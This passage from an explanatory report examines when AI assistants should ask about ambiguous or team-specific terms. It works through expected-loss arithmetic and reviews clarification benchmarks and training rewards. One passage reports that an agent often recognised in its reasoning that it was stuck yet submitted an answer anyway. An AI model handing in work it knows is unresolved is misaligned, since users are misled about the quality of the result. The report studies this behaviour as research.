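### Whether the mistake can be undone

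The simple rule assumes that a wrong action costs L whatever happens next. If the user may catch the mistake in time, the expected loss from going ahead is

(1 − p) × [d × k + (1 − d) × L]

where d is the chance that the user catches it and k is the cost of putting it right. Suppose an engineer who gets advice about the wrong Atlas notices 90% of the time and needs 3 minutes to correct it. With p = 0.69 and L = 60, the expected loss falls from 18.6 minutes to 2.7, so the assistant should still ask, though the case is much weaker. With p = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.87 minutes, and it should go ahead.

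Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar change. In one version of their task, the first answer was final, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. Their system was the only method that asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it then needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

A low k helps only if the user sees the mistake. For the manager's count, k is low but d is close to zero, so the expected loss is close to (1 − p)L. With code, d may be high, but parts left over from the first reading can make k large.

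### Whether the answer is in the files

Searching the team's documents takes none of the engineer's time, so it can be worth doing even when the assistant is 99% sure what the word means and asking the engineer wouldn't be worthwhile.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, provide some evidence on which facts agents can find for themselves. They left a piece of information out of each of 84 agent tasks and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. On one set of short tasks, these were the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

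| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| The data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Telling agents about the goal helped a great deal at the start and almost not at all after the halfway point. The benefit of naming the data source fell more gradually, probably because agents could find some of that information by exploring. Naming the source at the very end left them worse off than not naming it at all.

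These are again mostly cases of missing detail, but the paper opens with an invented example of a local sense. An agent spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters. An agent that doubted the meaning of "quarterly" could look up the firm's fiscal calendar. But some facts aren't in any file, such as which of two definitions the manager wants for this report. More searching won't find those and may turn up a plausible wrong answer.

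### Whether the user is there

A question takes a minute when the user is at the keyboard. But if the engineer hands over a job at six in the evening and the assistant stops to ask at seven, it may lose the whole night. If 8 hours of work are at stake and the assistant's reading has a 0.69 probability of being right, the expected loss from a wrong reading is 0.31 × 480, or about 149 minutes, so a one-minute question before the engineer leaves is clearly worth asking. An hour later, the same question could mean seven hours of waiting, so the assistant should go ahead if it can do so safely.

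Agents don't seem to time their questions this way. Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An assistant that has missed its chance to ask the engineer what "Atlas" means can still begin with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, keep a copy of anything it changes, and state its interpretation at the top of the results clearly enough for the engineer to check. It should not do anything it couldn't reverse by morning, such as restarting the live billing service or deleting its logs.

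The manager is still at the keyboard, and the figure is about to go to the board. Suppose correcting the report afterwards would take two hours. Even if the assistant is 95% sure of its definition of "active customer", proceeding without asking would waste an expected 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes. Asking would take one minute of the manager's time, so the assistant should ask.

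## How noticing is tested and trained

The rule for when to ask can't help an assistant that never considers that "Atlas" might not have its usual meaning. Developers can try to train assistants to notice such words, but they first need a way to measure whether an assistant does.

### What a fair test needs

If every item in a test contained a local sense, an assistant that questioned every word would get full marks. A fair test would use matched pairs, in which the same sentence appears in two contexts and a word has its default sense in one and a local sense in the other. The engineer's message about Atlas could appear once for a team that uses the cloud database and once for the team with the billing service. Because the wording is identical, a model couldn't pass by treating certain words or clumsy phrasing as signs of a local sense.

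The two contexts must differ in something the assistant can find, such as a page in the team's files. Otherwise it could only ask in both cases or in neither.

An assistant should get credit only when it gets both items in a pair right. One that always assumed the default sense, or always assumed a local sense, would get half the items right but no complete pairs. One that chose between the two senses at random would get a quarter of the pairs right.

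The test shouldn't hint that a word may have an unusual meaning, because an assistant in ordinary use gets no such warning. Even a tool for asking the user questions is a slight hint, so the test should offer it in both halves of every pair. Without the tool, an assistant that noticed the problem might be unable to act on it. In Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, three coding agents with built-in question tools seldom used them, sometimes because the surrounding software strongly discouraged or prevented questions during the work.

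Finally, the test needs separate scores for noticing that the word may have a local sense, finding the right meaning, and still using that meaning many replies later. A single score would not distinguish an assistant that never suspected the word referred to a billing service from one that learned this and later forgot.

None of the benchmarks below seems to meet all these requirements. In a related design, Ji and colleagues varied the wording of an instruction and kept the system and the right action the same. A test of local senses needs the reverse, with fixed wording and a changing context. *ClarEval* (2026) tests individual words such as "organize", which may or may not mean that the user wants a list sorted. But "organize" is vague for everyone, unlike "Atlas", which has a meaning that only the team knows.

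### Why most alarms would be false

Local senses may be rare among the requests an assistant receives, so even a fairly good detector can annoy users with unnecessary questions. Suppose a detector catches 70% of local senses and raises a false alarm on 20% of ordinary requests. If 2% of requests contain a local sense, the detector will raise an average of 1.4 true alarms and 19.6 false ones per 100 requests. If the assistant asks a question after each alarm, only about one question in fifteen will be needed.

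In general,

share of questions needed = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of requests with a local sense, h is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of ordinary requests that set off a false alarm.

In a matched test, where half the items have a local sense, the same detector would raise 35 true alarms and 10 false ones per 100 items, so 78% of its questions would be needed. A developer should therefore take h and f from the test, but estimate b from real requests. The 2% used here is an assumption, and b is probably much higher for a team with a lot of jargon than for someone asking about recipes.

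Catching more local senses would hardly improve the ratio of useful questions to unnecessary ones. Even a detector that caught all of them would lead to about eleven questions for each useful one if it still raised false alarms on 20% of ordinary requests. A detector that caught 70% would have to cut its false alarms to 1.4% of ordinary requests for half the questions to be useful.

This is harder still for a detector that checks each word separately. If it checks 20 words per request and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each ordinary word, it will raise a false alarm on about 18% of ordinary requests (1 − 0.99^20).

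If one question in fifteen is useful and each takes a minute, the user spends 15 minutes for every misreading caught. That is reasonable if a misreading would waste two hours, as with the manager's report to the board, but not if it would waste five minutes. The assistant could also respond to an alarm by searching the team's files, and ask only if the search found a second meaning or was inconclusive. The 19.6 false alarms would then take much less of the user's time.

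### Software tasks with the detail removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest existing model for such a test. It compares complete and incomplete versions of the same task. The study started with 500 reports of real software problems that human reviewers had judged sufficiently detailed. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a summary that described the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to solve it.

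The study has three stages. The first tests whether an agent asks questions more often when it gets a summary than when it gets the full report. The second measures how much useful information the agent gets by questioning a simulated user, who has the full report. The third tests whether the agent can use the answers to fix the software.

The researchers tried three instructions for the first stage. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully for gaps, and the strong one told it that success depended on having every relevant detail. The last column below shows the result of the base-rate formula if 2% of requests lack essential detail.

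| Model and instruction | Asked when detail was missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Share of questions needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91% | 24% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 94% | 93% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any of the three | 0% | 0% | No questions |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 ask more of the questions it needed to and fewer unnecessary ones. This is unusual, since a similar instruction made Qwen3.5-27B question complete requests too. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every request, complete or not, so its 94% is not evidence of noticing.

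In the third stage, the researchers required the models to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there, while Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about things they could have found in the code.

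These scores probably overstate how well the same models would notice a local sense. The summaries were much vaguer than the full reports, and in some ways vaguer than real incomplete reports. All three instructions also mentioned that something might be missing, and without such an instruction the models almost never asked.

GPT-4o also had to keep specific terms when it removed the details. In one case, Qwen 3 Coder asked whether "properties" meant the Python feature, and the simulated user said yes. An assistant should ask the same kind of question about Atlas, but "properties" had its usual meaning for Python programmers.

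### Results for newer models

Separating noticing from programming seems to help. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of a similar set of incomplete software tasks when it worked as a single agent, and 69.4% when a separate agent looked for missing information.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, wrote three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some of the database tasks depend on an undefined term, such as "overcrowded" schools or "quick" pit stops. These terms resemble "active customer", because an analyst could easily choose a plausible cut-off and get a normal-looking result.

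The researchers score the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If it found four of five gaps but needed 50 questions to do so, its precision would be 8% and its Ask-F1 about 14.5%. These are the results for database tasks, where an agent succeeded if at least one of three attempts was right:

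| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On programming tasks, none of these models succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. The tests are demanding, since an agent fails if it leaves even one gap unresolved. Newer models have appeared since.

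The agents mostly found the gaps while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the request and couldn't look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An assistant might therefore be more likely to notice that "active customer" doesn't have its usual meaning after it has seen a column of contract dates than when it first reads the question.

Noticing a problem didn't always lead to asking about it. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A test that counted only questions would miss these cases.

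Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would interrupt a clear request. *LHAW* (2026) includes some cases where the agent can succeed without the missing detail. In one set of 20 such tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 90% of the time without a user to ask. Where the detail was critical, its success rate fell from 100% to 14% without a user, and rose to 70% when one was available. A fair test needs both kinds of case, because an assistant should sometimes proceed without asking about a harmless gap.

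*CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that methods that leave decisions about asking to the model still often miss necessary questions. Its own method first collects a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. This method worked better than three others with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Right answers without noticing

An assistant can get the right answer without noticing that a word has a local sense. If it happened to count contracts instead of purchases, it would give the manager the right figure, 2,040, without suspecting that "active" could mean anything else. Also in October, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separated such answers from those the agent gave after asking about everything that was unclear.

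The researchers took database questions with several known ambiguities each, mostly from BIRD-Interact. They first ruled out questions that an agent would get wrong even if it understood them. For each question, they wrote an invented conversation in which the agent had already asked about every ambiguity and the user had answered. Claude Opus 4.8 continued the conversation and wrote the query. If it still failed, they dropped the question. This filtering by "oracle clarification" left 171 of 300 questions in one set and 225 of 600 in another.

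A test of local senses could use the same filter. If a model can't answer the engineer's question even when told that Atlas is the billing service, its failure without that information is little evidence of whether it noticed the local sense. But the filter keeps questions that suit the model used for filtering, so the questions would need to be filtered separately for each model.

Li and colleagues also found that agents often give up questions they have already thought of. Told to plan their questions in advance, agents planned 4.1 per task on the smaller set but asked only 3.3. The researchers therefore kept the list in separate software, called PlanPool. The agent could add questions or drop them, but it couldn't submit an answer until it had dealt with every question on the list. These are the results on the smaller set:

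| Outcome | Agent left to itself | With PlanPool |
|---|---|---|
| Right, after asking about every ambiguity | 33.9% | 49.1% |
| Right, but with an ambiguity left unasked | 40.4% | 32.2% |
| Wrong, with an ambiguity left unasked | 17.0% | 8.2% |
| Questions per task | 2.3 | 4.2 |

On the larger set, PlanPool raised the number of questions from 2.0 to 3.6, but the share of right answers stayed at 67.1%. Forcing an agent to ask ten questions instead of two raised its share of right answers on the smaller set from 64.9% to 88.9%, but wasted some of its questions. On average, 2.9 were about things that didn't matter, and the user couldn't answer another 1.8.

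Li and colleagues treat it as undesirable for an agent to answer correctly without asking about an ambiguity, since its assumption might be wrong next time. But some of these answers may have come from sound inference, which people who want assistants to work out meanings for themselves would count as a success. Inference could be distinguished from guessing with matched pairs, in which the same request appears in two contexts where the user means different things. Only an agent that was using the context would change its answer.

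One of their examples comes close to a name collision. A user wanted museum objects ranked by the Conservation Priority Index, and the database had a column called ConservePriorityScore. The agent asked whether to use that column. The user said no, because the index had to be calculated from other ratings.

However, the agent's instructions said that the request was ambiguous and that the agent would be fired if it misunderstood the user. Every question in the test was also ambiguous. The study therefore measures how thoroughly an agent resolves ambiguities it is looking for, and can't show whether it would notice one unprompted.

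### Rewarding what a reply leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi judged a clarifying question by where it led one turn later, instead of rating it on its own. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look several turns ahead:

1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second model, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation with it for a few turns.
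3. A program scores the whole conversation, and the average over several such continuations becomes the reward for the reply.
4. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The score is

reward = success at the task − penalty for length + score for engagement

A program or another model judges success by comparing the result with a reference answer. A model scores engagement. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1.

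The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on document editing, programming and maths, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They compared it with the same model only told to ask questions. The trained model's success rate was 13.0% in programming, up from 11.0%, and 16.5% in maths, up from 12.5%. Its edited documents were also slightly more similar to the target. In a writing study with 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

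A reference answer would also avoid the problem of outside raters sharing the assistant's default sense of "active customer". If the reference answer is 2,040, a reply of 1,310 gets no reward for success, even if the simulated manager is happy with it. But whoever writes the training tasks has to include local senses, because training on public maths problems can't teach a model to check whether "Atlas" has its usual meaning.

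The mix of training requests also affects whether a model learns to ask. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and asking a question first deducts 0.1. If half the requests use a word in a local sense that the model can discover only by asking, always asking scores 0.9 on average and always answering scores 0.5. If only 2% do, always asking still scores 0.9, but always answering scores 0.98. Training on many ambiguous requests could therefore teach a model to question ordinary ones, while training on a realistic mix could teach it never to ask. To do better than both strategies, the model has to learn which clues make a local sense more likely.

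The length penalty slightly lowers the score for every question, whether or not the question was needed. The engagement score could cancel this reduction if the judge rates lively conversations higher.

Wu and colleagues also used the rewards to rank the possible replies at each turn, then trained the model on contrasting pairs, making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. For local senses, some pairs would have to favour asking and others answering directly, or the model would learn only to ask more. Asking about Atlas should rank above a direct answer for the billing team, but below it for a team that uses the database. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that earlier work, including a similar contrastive method by Chen and colleagues, typically left out only one detail at a time.

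### Rewarding the question itself

Simulating what happens after every question is expensive if an agent then works for 30 steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, rewarded the questions directly. They removed information from real software reports and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, first on 3,000 examples of good questions and then by reinforcement on another 1,000 reports. The reward is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

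- The report doesn't already answer the question.
- The question isn't a stock one that would suit any report.
- The user can answer it, which the researchers judged by whether the full report contained the answer.
- It concerns the kind of information that matters most for fixing the software, such as an error message.

Given 250 incomplete reports, a coding agent solved 22.4% of the problems without asking questions, compared with 41.6% when given the full reports. Working from the incomplete reports, it solved 36.8% with the trained model's questions (3.0 per report) and 35.6% with GPT-5's (5.1 per report). Question-asking was tested only on incomplete reports, so the study can't show whether training also reduced questions about complete ones.

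This reward could discourage questions about local senses. A team's report about Atlas would rarely explain what Atlas is, because everyone on the team knows. "What is Atlas?" would then count as a question the user can't answer, although any engineer on the team could. "What do you mean by…?" could also be asked about almost any report, so it could lose marks as a stock question.

Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train a model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks in each field. The model got 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also got a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks in each field, it found more of the gaps and a larger share of its questions were useful. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

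Without the final bonus, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful, because a useful question earns 0.3 and a useless one loses 0.1. In a task with four gaps, the bonus adds 0.25 for each gap found, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A model trained this way should tend not to ask questions that are needed only one time in fifteen. But every training task had several gaps, so the model may learn to overestimate how often gaps occur and how likely its questions are to be useful.

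### Learning to keep what a partner said

Biswesh Mohapatra and colleagues at the Articulab research group have worked on what happens after a speaker gives or corrects information. Articulab's *Conversational Grounding* describes a test with pairs of fluent replies, only one of which takes account of a correction. If a speaker says "chair" then changes it to "table", a model should give a higher probability to the reply about the table. Smaller models often continued to represent the chair internally.

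Ordinary training shows a model which words to produce but not which to avoid. The researchers therefore used a positive signal for the reply that followed the correction and added a negative one for the reply that ignored it. They report that this worked in models with about 7 billion parameters, though their summary gives no figures. The method should be useful when an engineer says "No, our Atlas", but it requires somebody to have made a correction already.

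In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested memory over a longer conversation. Their benchmark, IndiRef, has 400 questions about recorded dialogues in which people described rooms or pictures to each other. A question might be about the colour of the sofa in the second house the speaker visited. The dialogue may mention several sofas, so a model can't succeed by searching for the word. People answered 87.5% of questions correctly in a validation study, but none of the five models reached 50% in every category, even when given the whole dialogue.

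To train Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers built a simulated world, generated conversations between two people exploring it, and wrote about 600 questions with known answers. They rewarded the model for answering correctly. Its average accuracy across the eight groups of questions, as judged by another model, rose from 32% to about 50%. Putting worked examples and fuller instructions in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 49%, so training helped very little more than a better prompt did.

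They also tried to train the model to write better notes for later use, but accuracy fell in nearly every group of questions with a fixed template, and almost to zero without one. The reward depended on the final answer, so poor notes sometimes earned a reward because of a lucky guess in a later step, and good notes went unrewarded because of a later mistake in using them. A glossary that an assistant writes for itself could have the same problem.

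IndiRef is therefore closest to the third score in a fair test, which measures whether the model keeps a meaning. The model never has to decide whether to ask, so the benchmark can't measure needless questions.

### What simulated users give away

Most of these studies use a language model to play the user who answers the questions. This is cheap and repeatable, but the simulated user may explain a word's local meaning more readily than a real person would.

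The simulated user in Li and colleagues' test has a list of the ambiguities and the correct query, and the one in HiL-Bench has a list of gaps and their exact solutions. A real manager has no list that marks "active customer" as needing explanation, so if an assistant asked, "Do you mean customers who are active now?", the manager would just say yes. A simulated user with the definition on its list might well reply that an active customer is anyone with a signed contract.

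A simulated user can also be less helpful than a person. The one in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" to any question that doesn't address a listed gap. A real engineer asked which server Atlas runs on might explain that Atlas is the billing service. So the simulation could make an assistant look better or worse than it would with real people, and none of these studies has measured which happens with local senses.

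The choice of simulated user affects what a model learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and then tested them with 283 people. One simulated user was an ordinary model told to play a person, and the other was a model trained on real messages from people to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user over the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time.

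In a separate automated test, using a larger model to play the user didn't produce a better assistant, so the problem may not go away as models improve. But CollabLLM also used a model to play the user, and real people preferred the result. The two studies used different models and tasks, and CollabLLM's tasks had a definite target, which may have made a realistic user less important. Suh and colleagues found that their realistic user helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no reliable difference in maths or programming.

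Even messages from real users may not help much with local senses, because people who use a word in their own way seldom explain it. A better simulated engineer would know facts about Atlas, such as when it sends invoices and who looks after it, and would use the name without being told that it is ambiguous. The simulated engineer would object only when a reply contradicted one of those facts. Researchers could then compare it with real engineers by counting how many replies each accepts before saying that Atlas isn't a database.
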